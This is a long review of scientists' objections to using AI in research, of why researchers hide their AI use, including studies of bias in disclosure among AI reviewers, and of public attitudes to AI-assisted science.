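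Some scientists also avoid AI because they enjoy doing the work themselves, although only nine of the 210 non-users gave this reason. The non-users were explaining why they didn't use AI to write code, and many scientists code only as a means to an end. Enjoyment may matter more for the part of research that drew them to science.

### Responsibility and authorship

If a published result is wrong, someone has to answer questions about it, correct it and take the consequences. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that AI can't do this because nobody can hold it morally responsible, so it can't be an author and people should not call it a scientist. Researchers who use AI agents must oversee them, disclose what they contributed and answer for the results.

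This view settles who is to blame but leaves that person with a practical problem. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) points out that an AI agent may make thousands of decisions without human involvement, which makes it hard to see what happened, say who was responsible and reproduce the result. A researcher who signs a paper after reading only its conclusion is accountable for choices she never knew about.

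Scientists have long answered for work they did not do. A senior biologist signs papers that rest on her students' experiments and on software she could not have written. But she can ask a student why he discarded a sample, and he has a reputation to protect. An AI agent can also give an explanation, but it loses nothing if the explanation is false.

The PhD students were less comfortable handing writing and analysis to AI than literature searches. Angelini and Lyrvall suggest that responsibility may be the reason, but they call this tentative, since the students might simply have thought AI was worse at writing and analysis.

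### Results without understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that AI could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They described three ways in which scientists might overestimate what they know:

- A scientist may believe that she understands something more deeply than she does, because an AI system can predict or explain it. (Messeri and Crockett call this an illusion of explanatory depth.)
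- She may believe that she is exploring every hypothesis worth testing, when she is exploring only those that AI tools can test (an illusion of exploratory breadth).
- She may believe that an AI tool has no point of view, when its training data and its developers have given it one (an illusion of objectivity).

For example, a biologist might use a model that correctly predicts which mutations cause a disease, and mistakenly think she therefore knows why they cause it. She might also, without noticing, stop studying diseases for which no such model exists, which would narrow her view of biology. Messeri and Crockett feared that whole fields could narrow in this way and become what they called monocultures, in which a few methods and viewpoints crowd out the rest.

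Messeri and Crockett argue that AI poses risks, but they didn't measure whether scientists who use it overestimate their understanding, and neither did the other research in this section. Their worry is about people who think they understand, which is different from the complaint that AI is a black box. Scientists can reply to that complaint by pointing out that they already use many things they don't fully understand. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. This doesn't address Messeri and Crockett's worry, because a scientist who knows she is using a black box is not under an illusion.

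### A narrower, more crowded literature

AI may be good for individual scientists' careers and still bad for science. The best evidence is James Evans and his colleagues' analysis of more than 40 million papers, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024). It linked AI to faster careers but also to a narrower range of topics. Research using AI moved towards areas with the most data, and papers led to less follow-on work that engaged with them. Evans and his colleagues concluded that AI tools seem to automate established fields more than they open up new ones.

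A graduate student can train a model on the hundreds of thousands of protein structures that biologists have already worked out and publish within a year, but she can't do this for a deep-sea animal known from 30 specimens. If AI makes the protein project ten times faster and doesn't speed up the deep-sea one, more students will choose proteins, including some who find the deep sea more interesting.

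This study can't show that AI caused all of the narrowing, since scientists who adopt AI may already prefer fields with plenty of data. Its findings may also not hold for generative AI, which doesn't need a large dataset from the user's own field and so could make neglected subjects easier to enter. But chatbots could also suggest the same ideas to everybody. Automated laboratories may collect data in fields where they are scarce.

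Some critics expect poor work to crowd out good work. *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, a blog post by the mathematician Tasmin, predicts a flood of results that nobody has refined, explained or understood. It complains that people are already posting important counterexamples on social media without planning to write a paper, leaving mathematicians to tidy up.

### Scientists who refuse to use AI

Some scientists also object to how companies make AI. The AI Accountability Lab's *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026) lists environmental harm, exploitation of labour, data extraction, concentration of power and surveillance. It calls refusing to use the technology for these reasons "a valid position", though the group's work is largely evaluating generative AI.

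Among the 210 non-users, 45 cited ethics, as many as cited self-reliance. Twenty-five people mentioned the environment and 24 the practices of AI companies, with some mentioning both. Several objected to training on copyrighted work, which one called "basically theft". The 45 are about 5% of everyone surveyed, but only non-users had to give reasons, so the figure may leave out users who share these concerns.

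Refusal has also become organised. In June 2025 an *Open Letter* (2025) asked Dutch universities to stop adopting AI uncritically and to reconsider their financial ties with AI companies, which it compared to the tobacco and petroleum industries. *Des centaines de scientifiques appellent au boycott de l’IA générative* (2026), from the French environmental news site La Relève et La Peste, reported that several hundred scientists called in November 2026 for doctoral schools to support a boycott of generative AI in theses. The scientists said that AI was already making research more uniform and less creative.

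In *An open letter to academic colleagues consuming genAI*, François Rincon (2026), who writes about astrophysics and ecology, begged tenured colleagues to stop using generative AI. He was responding to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts, which he saw as marketing designed to make researchers afraid of missing out. Several younger colleagues had told him they felt sick about AI taking over their departments, while older ones had told him that refusing it would be "like refusing to use a computer".

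Some reasons for refusing to use AI depend on facts that could change. Developers could train models on licensed text, pay data labelers fairly and run their computers on clean electricity. All research uses energy, and even now a scientist who uses AI to avoid a month of unnecessary laboratory work may use less overall. But someone who believes that AI companies stole the work they trained on may refuse to benefit from it, even if doing so makes little difference.

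### Mathematics, where AI can already solve the problems

Mathematics shows which objections remain when AI becomes very good, because computers can check some proofs line by line. In November 2026, a computer confirmed an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the field's most famous problems, before people understood how the proof worked.

Mathematicians had been objecting before then. In September 2026 Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accepted that AI can solve major outstanding problems and could improve mathematical study, but argued that companies were harming mathematics by treating its problems as benchmarks. They described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In their view, a famous problem had been valuable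 because solving it required new ideas, which mathematicians then discussed, simplified and taught until a student could learn them from a textbook. They said AI companies often rushed to announce solutions without properly writing up the new methods or citing earlier work.

More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration within five days, but prominent mathematicians disagreed with it. Timothy Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, agreed that mathematics faces a crisis but would not sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) writes that some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, seek understanding in order to solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. His objection weakens the declaration's claim to represent mathematics, but it offers little comfort to problem-solvers,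 because AI competes most directly with them.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, predicted that the objections "will not age well". He said that what counts as understanding has changed before, and that mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully digested, including one whose proof is spread over thousands of pages. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agreed that understanding matters most, but pointed out that universities had spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they published. He thought it strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing what universities had rewarded.

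Doğan's point matters most to mathematicians without permanent jobs. Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed 268 early-career mathematicians, mostly graduate students, at nearly 60 institutions. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports that about 70% thought they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics since mid-July, while 9% thought they had become more likely. About 76% expected AI to make it harder to get a permanent post, and 77% felt less motivated to do research. Eighty-six respondents said they would be "very unhappy" if AI solved a problem they were working on, and six said they would be "very happy".

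Many respondents paid for AI even though more disliked using it for research (55%) than liked it (31%). According to 凤凰网's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, more than 60% of those who used AI in research bought their own subscriptions, and about 17% of all respondents paid $200 a month for ChatGPT's most expensive plan. One respondent explained the threat to jobs by saying that a university might pay $40,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher but $2,000 for a professor's use of AI.

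AI was also making mathematicians warier of one another. One research group told a visitor about a problem it had been working on for months, and everyone agreed not to use AI on it. A few days later the visitor emailed the group's leader a complete AI-generated proof. Other respondents had stopped talking about their current projects at conferences or listing ideas for future research in their papers. Some said their supervisors responded to questions by telling them to ask AI.

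The sample was small and self-selected. The students had planned the questionnaire for their own department, to support a letter about the problems AI was causing, so worried people had more reason to answer when it spread further. The survey also followed several months of dramatic announcements in mathematics. The true share of discouraged young mathematicians could be well below 70%, but opinion in the sample was so lopsided that a widespread loss of morale seems likely.

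Senior mathematicians have suggested that people could concentrate on "digesting" AI's proofs by simplifying and explaining them and putting them into textbooks. In a survey reported by 凤凰网, more than half of the respondents said they would rather leave if this were all that remained. Some asked who would pay for it and expected AI to take over this work too. Their most common reasons for choosing mathematics were to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty, while solving problems came third. The declaration says that ideas from AI need willing mathematicians to develop them, and the survey suggests there may not be enough.

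Mathematicians also disagree about what to do. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) contrasts Terence Tao with a mathematician named Weinreich. Tao signed the declaration but has said people must let go of old assumptions about intellect. Weinreich called for "total opposition to artificial mathematics" and wants departments to reserve some jobs for mathematicians who avoid AI and to give papers written without it more weight in promotions. Such papers would be hard to define, because it isn't clear whether they could cite results that AI had helped to prove.

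Others use AI while worrying about it. Baker (2026) has proved new theorems with AI and, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls it a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career". But he thinks the important question is how to protect what could be irreversibly destroyed. Etingof (2026), a mathematician at MIT, tells students to use AI to know more mathematics, and to follow the mathematics in anything they discuss with it.

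Courtesy between researchers can prevent some of the harm. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* describes two collaborations, one of which excluded generative AI on ethical grounds. In the other, a mathematician named Aluna used an OpenAI model to find a method that the article's author thinks would have taken his own team months. Aluna could have published first but invited the team to write a joint paper.

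Money and new hiring rules could help too. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation, with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced $15 million for mathematics, including workshops and checks of AI-generated results, 凤凰网 reports. Critics replied that the money would pay for only a few dozen two-year research posts and did nothing about permanent jobs. The German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann wants universities to stop hiring people mainly for being first to prove a theorem, and to give more weight to explaining clearly and opening new directions.

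### What better AI would change

The table sorts the objections by what would happen to them if AI became more capable and accurate while companies and universities carried on as they do now.

| Objection | Effect of better AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes mistakes | Remove | Mistakes become rarer |
| Checking takes too long | Remove in some fields | Computers can check proofs, but not whether a survey asked the right people |
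| Nobody can hold AI responsible | Leave alone | Accuracy doesn't make AI accountable |
| Companies exploit workers or use copyrighted work without permission | Leave alone | The objection is to how companies behave |
| AI harms the environment | Leave alone or strengthen | Models may become more efficient, but people may use them more |
| Scientists lose skills | Strengthen | They do less of the work themselves |
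| The work becomes less satisfying | Strengthen | AI takes over more of the interesting parts |
| Young scientists lose career prospects | Strengthen | Employers have less need of them |
| Research narrows and the literature grows crowded | Probably strengthen | AI users gain a bigger advantage, and papers become cheaper to produce |
| Results come without understanding | Could go either way | AI may explain its results better, or produce them faster than anyone can absorb them |

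The last row is the hardest to classify. Windows on Theory warns that people who think AI can't pose problems, write clear explanations or build theories will be disappointed. An AI that explained its proofs well would address part of the Fields medallists' complaint, because students could learn from it. But the problem that worries Messeri and Crockett could get worse, because clear and confident explanations make people think they have understood. Such an AI also would not help mathematicians who want to find the explanation themselves.

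Moving a row from "strengthen" to "remove" would mostly require institutions to change. A university could protect skills by making students do some analyses without AI, and protect careers by hiring as many young researchers as before. It might do neither if rival universities were publishing more by relying on AI.

The coding survey included 210 scientists who didn't use AI to write code in 2025, and their reasons give a rough idea of how the objections divide. Between 41 and 81 of them mentioned accuracy or lost time, which better tools would address. Between 45 and 90 mentioned self-reliance or ethics, which better tools would leave unchanged or make worse. The counts are ranges because one person could mention both reasons in a pair. AI tools have improved a lot since 2025, so many of those who complained about accuracy may have changed their minds. If so, the remaining objections are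 mostly ones that better AI can't resolve.

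## Why do researchers hide their use of AI?

Oxford University Press found in September 2026 that nearly half of journal authors don't fully acknowledge their AI use. It also asked more than 2,600 researchers about disclosure. Heaton (2026) reports in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* that 44% worried that admitting AI use would harm how others see their work, and 74% were unclear about what to disclose. Only 36% kept records of their AI use during research, so many others would struggle to give a full account later. One respondent made sure their AI use was "undetectable" because they weren't sure what to disclose.

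Some authors don't disclose their use of AI because nobody asks. *AI and the research system* (Research Agenda, 2026) reports that of 1,119 OUP respondents who had recently published a journal article, 42% said the journal had asked about AI use, 40% said it hadn't and 18% weren't sure. Among recent grant applicants, 61% said the funder hadn't asked.

Trivedi and colleagues report that in Springer Nature's 2025 survey, a third of researchers had never disclosed AI use when submitting or publishing, and 39% always did. The third may include people with nothing to disclose, since 31% did not report even occasional use. Customs also differ between fields, with 70% always disclosing in medicine and 34% in STEM subjects.

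### What published papers reveal

These surveys rely on researchers to report their own nondisclosure. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) instead searched the methods and acknowledgements of 75,172 papers published since 2023. They found 76 whose authors disclosed AI help with writing, about 0.1%. The share had risen to 0.43% by early 2025, but about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one with a disclosure. Around 70% of the 5,114 journals they examined had an AI policy, yet AI-written text spread as fast in those journals as in the rest.

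Their search would have missed authors who disclosed AI use only in a cover letter or submission form. Their statistical method also works on groups of papers, so it can't show which authors used AI, or whether they used it to rewrite paragraphs or only to correct grammar.

*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates AI use from 379 words, such as "delves", that became more common after ChatGPT's release. For example, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these" in December 2025, while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. Of every 100 abstracts, 67 would have been expected to lack the word, but 17 of those 67 contained it. If AI caused the change, it must have helped with at least a quarter of abstracts. Searching for many such words at once catches more AI-edited text, and by this method 89% of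 full papers showed signs of AI help.

The estimate assumes that human vocabulary would otherwise have followed its old trend, but people who read a lot of AI text may copy its words, and others may avoid them. Estimates also vary by method. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) put the share of 2024 papers with signs of AI at around 10%, while Holzwarth and colleagues, who argue that the older methods give only a minimum, put it at 52% for biomedicine. Even 10% is far more than the share of authors who disclosed AI use in the journals that He and Bu searched.

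Authors disclose much more when a conference asks them directly. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found AI statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and in 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. Many of the statements contained little information, and 95 ICLR submissions used the same one word for word.

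Mohapatra and Pruthi also asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary it was to disclose 21 uses of AI, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Generating synthetic data scored 4.02, proposing hypotheses 3.54, writing or editing code 2.96 and finding relevant literature 2.46. Ratings rose by about half a point if AI did most of the work. But 96.5% of the ICLR statements mentioned editing the paper, which respondents thought rarely needed disclosing, and only 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. This may be because authors use AI far more often for editing than for generating data. The respondents were self-selected, so they may care more about disclosure than most computer scientists do.

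### The cost of being honest

Suppose two researchers submit equally good papers to a journal that accepts 30% of submissions, and both had AI write their analysis code. One discloses this, and a sceptical reviewer marks her down, cutting her chance of acceptance to 25%. The other says nothing and keeps his 30% chance, unless someone finds out and the journal rejects his paper. He still has the better chance of acceptance if his risk of exposure is below one in six, because five-sixths of 30% is 25%. The real risk is probably much lower, since software for detecting AI text is unreliable.

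The penalty for disclosing could also grow. Authors who used AI lightly would probably stop disclosing first, because nobody would notice. Most of the remaining disclosures would then come from authors who relied on AI heavily, and readers would learn to treat any disclosure as a bad sign. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) draws on the economist George Akerlof's 1970 work on markets where buyers can't judge quality, and concludes that voluntary disclosure won't settle into a workable standard.

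Most experiments on the penalty for admitting AI use took place outside science. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with over 5,000 participants, and people who admitted using AI were consistently trusted less, according to University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. People were trusted even less when someone else exposed their AI use, according to University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less*, so a researcher who is likely to get caught would do better to admit it.

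*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes an experiment that asked 402 members of the American public about scientists who delegated parts of their research to a language model or to a PhD student. When the scientist used the model, participants found the delegation less morally acceptable, trusted the scientist less with future projects and expected less accurate work. The participants weren't researchers, and the experiment dates from 2023.

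People with relevant expertise were less hostile in an experiment on scientific abstracts. Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, showed 69 people with a background in machine learning three versions of each abstract: one written by people, one by an LLM, and one written by people but edited by the LLM. Participants rated the edited version best and the AI-written one worst. Those who knew which was which rated all three higher than those who had to guess, so openness helped. But the LLM was a small one, which may explain why its own abstracts did badly, and rating an abstract matters less than deciding whether to publish a paper.

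In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to a real decision, but with AI models as the reviewers. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the statement about AI use. Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews. The table shows how three of them changed their ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with their ratings of the same papers with a statement that the authors had used no AI.

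| What the statement said AI did | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished the writing | −0.05 | −0.06 | +0.07 |
| Planned and ran the experiments, with authors reviewing each step | −0.19 | −0.48 | −0.14 |
| Did all the work | −0.37 | −0.52 | −4.12 |

None of the six AI reviewers significantly penalised AI help with writing, and the four also tested on statements about coding or research help didn't penalise those either. All six penalised a paper that AI had supposedly produced alone. Three of them, including Sonnet and Argon but not Flash, gave a statistically significant penalty when an AI agent had run the experiments. In a simulated conference that accepted 27.4% of papers, those three rejected 8 to 18 percentage points more of their accepted papers once the authors admitted using an agent. Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has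 tested human reviewers in this way.

Together, the experiments suggest that a scientist who discloses that AI corrected her English is unlikely to be penalized, but one who discloses that an agent ran her experiments may be. Researchers therefore probably have the strongest incentive to hide the uses of AI that readers most want to know about. They may also benefit from keeping their disclosures vague. In an experiment on news writing, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that detailed disclosures lowered readers' trust while one-line disclosures did not.

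In *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2026), Avi Staiman, who says he has trained over 30,000 researchers in using AI responsibly, lists six reasons for not disclosing it. He puts fear first, but also cites confusing rules, extra work without a reward, publishers who rarely check, and authors who don't notice that their word processor or search engine has AI built in. His company, which edits and translates papers, receives growing numbers of requests to remove signs of AI from texts. This is one businessman's experience, but it fits OUP's findings.

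Peer reviewers can find it even harder to be open about using AI. Many journals forbid them to use it, so a reviewer who discloses it admits to breaking the rules.

### From statements to videos

Journals have mostly responded with more disclosure rules. Between January and October 2025, nearly 800 more of the journals in He and Bu's study began requiring disclosure, which brought the share to about 85%.

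Disclosure rules do little if nobody enforces them. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, helped select papers for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, writes that at least 12 of the 42 papers he handled were poor and relied heavily on AI. For one of these, the authors admitted that they had never read the paper and were testing whether AI-generated papers could get past referees. SODA required disclosure, but the rule was vague, and authors who broke it rarely faced discipline. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, decided it could not rely on authors' declarations for its 2026 position papers and began auditing suspect submissions.

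The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now also checks whether authors understand their papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI lets people solve important problems without understanding them, and that such authors probably couldn't answer questions about their results. For its 2027 meeting, STOC limits each author to five papers and publishes all submissions with the authors' names. Its *Call for Papers* requires authors to disclose substantive AI use but not minor copy-editing.

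STOC also requires a 20- to 30-minute video for each paper, in which a visible author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and the difficulties. Its *Author Video Instructions* let authors prepare slides with AI, but a person must give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

The video gives researchers less reason to hide their use of AI, because hiding it doesn't help if they can't explain the proof, and admitting it does them less harm if they can. But the video may favour confident speakers, and reviewers don't have to watch it. STOC lists 1,665 submissions, so watching all the videos would take at least 555 hours.

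### Who gets the credit in mathematics

Mathematicians have become much more open about using AI. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). Pressure from colleagues may explain some of this. In September, Hendrik De Bie of Ghent University checked a week of new papers in two areas of mathematics for AI statements. He also wanted to politely remind authors of their responsibility to report their methods, he explains in *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026).

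Disclosing AI use raises the question of who deserves credit for the result. Quanta reports that OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company and Anthropic lists Claude as the author, while the Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves credit for humans.

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes giving authors no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if they did it by hand. Credit would go to human contributions that AI can't replace, such as choosing the problem or making a decisive observation. Under this rule, authors would gain nothing by hiding their use of AI, because they would lose the same credit either way. But AI's abilities change every few months, so a mathematician could spend a year on a proof and find that it no longer earns credit.

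András Juhász of the University of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to enlarge public mathematical knowledge, whether the discoveries come from people, AI or both. That goal may suit a professor with a permanent job better than a graduate student who needs credit for discoveries to get one.

### How silence could delay acceptance

Hidden use makes surveys understate adoption, because some people who hide AI use from editors will also hide it from pollsters. Holzwarth and colleagues suspect this, but the gap between their 89% and the lower survey figures doesn't prove it. Their figure is a share of papers, not of researchers, and one author is enough to leave signs of AI in a paper. If 30% of researchers wrote with AI and each paper had six authors, chosen at random, 88% of papers would have at least one author who did. Anonymous surveys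 probably understate adoption much less than published statements do. Still, if researchers become more willing to admit using AI, surveys will show adoption rising even if nobody's habits have changed.

Silence also makes colleagues slower to realise that a practice is common. Suppose seven of the ten people in a department draft papers with AI, but only one says so. Each of the other six users may think that almost everyone else disapproves, and so stay silent too. The AI use that people do notice is often careless, such as when a paper contains invented references. Staiman finds that researchers trust their own judgement about AI but not other people's, as one would expect if they mostly see other people's mistakes.

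Compulsory disclosure could correct this impression. Leysen and colleagues read the AI statements in 160 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, which requires them, and none of the authors said they had used no AI. But learning that a practice is common doesn't always make people comfortable with it. Mathematicians became more open about AI in 2026, but the early-career mathematicians who answered the MIT students' survey that autumn were mostly discouraged.

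Disclosure may become pointless once everyone uses AI. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right*, a post on a website for recommender systems researchers, reports that the Association for Computing Machinery no longer requires authors to disclose AI-assisted writing. A reader of The Scholarly Kitchen argued that authors are responsible for every word they submit, so it doesn't matter whether they used AI. A commenter on Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) has used voice recognition software for years because of a disability and would resent having to declare it alongside ChatGPT.

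Universal disclosure might also remove most of the penalty, because a conference that accepts a fixed share of papers would accept the same ones if every paper lost the same number of points. However, Leysen and colleagues caution that their AI reviewers marked some papers down more than others.

The argument is convincing for grammar and phrasing, because readers learn nothing from a statement that everyone makes. It is weaker for research that AI agents carry out, because readers still need to know which steps a person checked. Staiman says even good reviewers can miss some misuse of AI, so judging the finished paper isn't enough. If other publishers follow the ACM, authors will have less to hide about their writing, but colleagues will no longer learn from their statements how common AI-assisted writing has become.

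## What does the public think of AI-assisted science?

Many people in Britain want public money spent on science but not on science that uses generative AI. In *Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research*, support for public funding was 77% for research in general but 42% for research involving generative AI. The researchers preregistered the survey, recording their plans before collecting any answers, which makes it harder to pick out the most striking of many comparisons afterwards.

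If everyone answered both questions, the 35-point gap means that at least 35% of the sample backed science funding in general but would not back it for research that uses generative AI. That is nearly half of the people who backed it in general. The gap doesn't show that most people oppose such research, because someone who doesn't support it may be neutral or undecided. The researchers say they did not find blanket rejection of AI in science.

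Some people might dislike scientists delegating their work to anyone, so *Judgments of research co-created by generative AI* (Niszczota and Conway, 2023) compared delegating research to an LLM with delegating it to a PhD student. Participants rated delegating to the student higher by 0.78 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers spread) for moral acceptability, 0.80 for trust in the scientist and 0.85 for the expected accuracy and quality of the work. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.78 would put the average rating for the LLM below about 78% of the ratings for the student.

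These effects are large, and delegation alone can't explain them. However, the participants answered in 2023, when chatbots made far more mistakes. People may expect better work from an LLM now, but they won't necessarily find using one more acceptable.

### Weather forecasts and medicines

Americans seem much more welcoming of AI when pollsters ask about particular scientific uses. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked 5,023 adults what role AI should play in ten areas of life. The table shows the results for five of those areas, from *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025). Respondents not shown were unsure or didn't answer.

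| Area | Big role | Small role | No role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 35% | 39% | 12% |
| Developing new medicines | 31% | 35% | 18% |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 23% | 38% | 22% |
| Making decisions about how to govern the country | 4% | 23% | 60% |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 3% | 8% | 73% |

In a Pew survey, 74% of Americans wanted AI to have at least a small role in weather forecasting, and 66% in developing medicines. Support was similar for using it to search for financial crimes or benefit fraud (70% each). Pew concluded that Americans are most open to AI for analysing large amounts of data.

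The 66% who agreed to "at least a small role" for AI would include someone who would let a drug company use it to sort records, but not to choose which compounds to test. Fewer than a third of respondents wanted AI to have a big role in developing medicines. Half of all respondents said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, so many people approve of these uses without being enthusiastic about AI.

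Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random. Of the panel members invited to this survey, 88% took part, but the overall response rate is 3% after counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pew weights the answers to match the population on traits such as age, education and politics, but weighting can't fully correct for people who avoid surveys.

### Supporting research and expecting harm

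A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey found that support and worry often go together. The researchers questioned 2,519 US adults through an online panel in October 2025. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% agreed at least somewhat that they support "research that involves artificial intelligence", including only 10% who agreed strongly, while about 20% disagreed.

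The team also asked what effects using AI in science and technology would have. The table gives the share who agreed at least somewhat with each statement.

| Using AI in science and technology will... | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Have unintended consequences that are harmful | 69.5% |
| Allow humanity to push beyond its current limits | 65.9% |
| Blur the line between humans and machines too much | 64.4% |
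| Cross boundaries that should never be crossed | 59.4% |
| Have unintended outcomes that are valuable | 51.7% |
| Make life better for the average person | 45.4% |
| Allow us to control nature in ways that humans shouldn't | 39.7% |
| Make life worse for the average person | 34.9% |

At least 31% of respondents must have both supported AI research and expected harmful consequences, because the two shares add up to 131%. By the same reasoning, at least 21% expected both harmful and valuable surprises. People tend to agree with pollsters' statements, which may have inflated these figures. But respondents didn't agree with every statement, since only 39.7% feared too much control over nature.

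*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found in the Annenberg survey that fear of unintended consequences also explains most of the difference between Americans' opinions of AI scientists and of other scientists.

Someone can have most of these worries and still think the benefits of AI are worth it. But about 27% of the Wisconsin respondents agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of the potential benefits, while almost half disagreed. Those who agreed would presumably still object if AI led to a cure for a disease.

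The 61% is an imperfect measure of support for AI-assisted science. "Research that involves artificial intelligence" could mean a biologist using AI or an engineer building it. Respondents also read a description of AI before answering, which mentioned self-driving cars, face recognition, film recommendations, medical research, the military and law enforcement, but not scientists using chatbots.

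Support also varied with respondents' views of science. The researchers scored people on how much they trust science as a source of knowledge, accept scientists' role in public decisions and believe that science benefits society. Among those with high scores, 75% supported research involving AI, compared with 50% of those with low scores.

People in Britain view scientists more favourably than AI. *Public Attitudes to Science 2025* (2025), an Ipsos survey of 5,281 people aged 16 or over, found that 82% thought scientists make a valuable contribution to society. The share who think the harmful effects of science outweigh its benefits has fallen from 32% in 1988 to 13%. Only 33% thought the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, while 36% thought the opposite. For vaccinating people against diseases, the figures were 80% and 6%.

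Ipsos asked the questions about benefits and risks only of people who felt informed about AI to some extent, so the 33% and 36% leave out those who felt they knew nothing about it. Ipsos' researchers point out in *The application of science*, a chapter on these results, that people feel relatively well informed about AI but are still divided over it, as they are over genetically modified crops. They conclude that fear of the unknown can't be the whole explanation, and that telling people more about AI may not reassure them.

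In 2019, 69% of British people were confident that scientists thoroughly consider the risks of new technologies before anyone uses them. By 2025, that share had also fallen, to 55%. Some of the fall may come from a change of method, because Ipsos moved from face-to-face interviews to mostly online questionnaires between the two surveys, and people may admit doubts more readily online.

### Who objects most

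In the UK funding survey, the use of generative AI reduced support for research most among people who were scientifically literate, politically liberal, younger or female. The result for scientific literacy is surprising, because educated Americans are more favourable to AI in science than less educated ones. In Pew's survey, 85% of people with postgraduate degrees wanted AI to have some role in developing medicines, compared with 52% of those with no more than a high school diploma. For weather forecasting, the figures were 88% and 62%.

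The two findings are compatible because the UK researchers measured a drop in support and Pew measured the level of support. The invented figures below, which assume each group is half the population, show how one group could have both the bigger drop and the higher level.

| Group | Support for funding research | Support if it uses generative AI | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| More scientifically literate | 90% | 48% | 42 points |
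| Less scientifically literate | 64% | 36% | 28 points |
| Everyone | 77% | 42% | 35 points |

People who know a lot about science probably support funding it more to begin with, so their support has more room to fall. They may also know more about how generative AI goes wrong.

Wisconsin's figures on support for federal funding of research that involves AI are also levels, and they fit this explanation. Support was 54.5% among people with a four-year college degree and 35% among those with a high school education or less. It was 54% among Democrats and 45% among Republicans.

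Women and young people were less favorable toward AI in both the British and American surveys. In Wisconsin's survey, 40% of women supported federal funding for AI research, compared with 54% of men. Support was 37% among people aged 18 to 25 and 47% or 48% in every older age group.

Young Americans also saw the most risk, with 57% of those aged 18 to 25 thinking AI would be very or extremely risky for society, compared with 53% of those aged 26 to 35, 47% of those aged 36 to 64 and 44% of those aged 65 or over. Pew similarly found that 61% of adults under 30 thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, compared with 42% of those aged 65 or over, even though the younger group was much more likely to interact with AI several times a day.

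Some of this may have little to do with AI. In Britain, Ipsos found that people aged 16 to 24 were less likely than others to think that scientists make a valuable contribution, or that the government should fund research without immediate benefits. That could explain low support among the young, but not why mentioning generative AI reduces their support more than other people's.

If young people keep these views as they age, public discomfort will grow, because the older people they replace are the least worried. But young people's views may change. Many people under 25 are about to look for their first job, and their worries about AI may ease once they have one.

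### Too fast, or wrong in itself

Disliking how fast AI is developing is different from disliking its use in research. One person may be glad that chemists use AI to search for antibiotics but want companies to slow down until governments have written rules. Another may think that scientists should write their own papers, however slowly AI develops. Regulation or a delay might satisfy the first person but wouldn't address the second person's objection.

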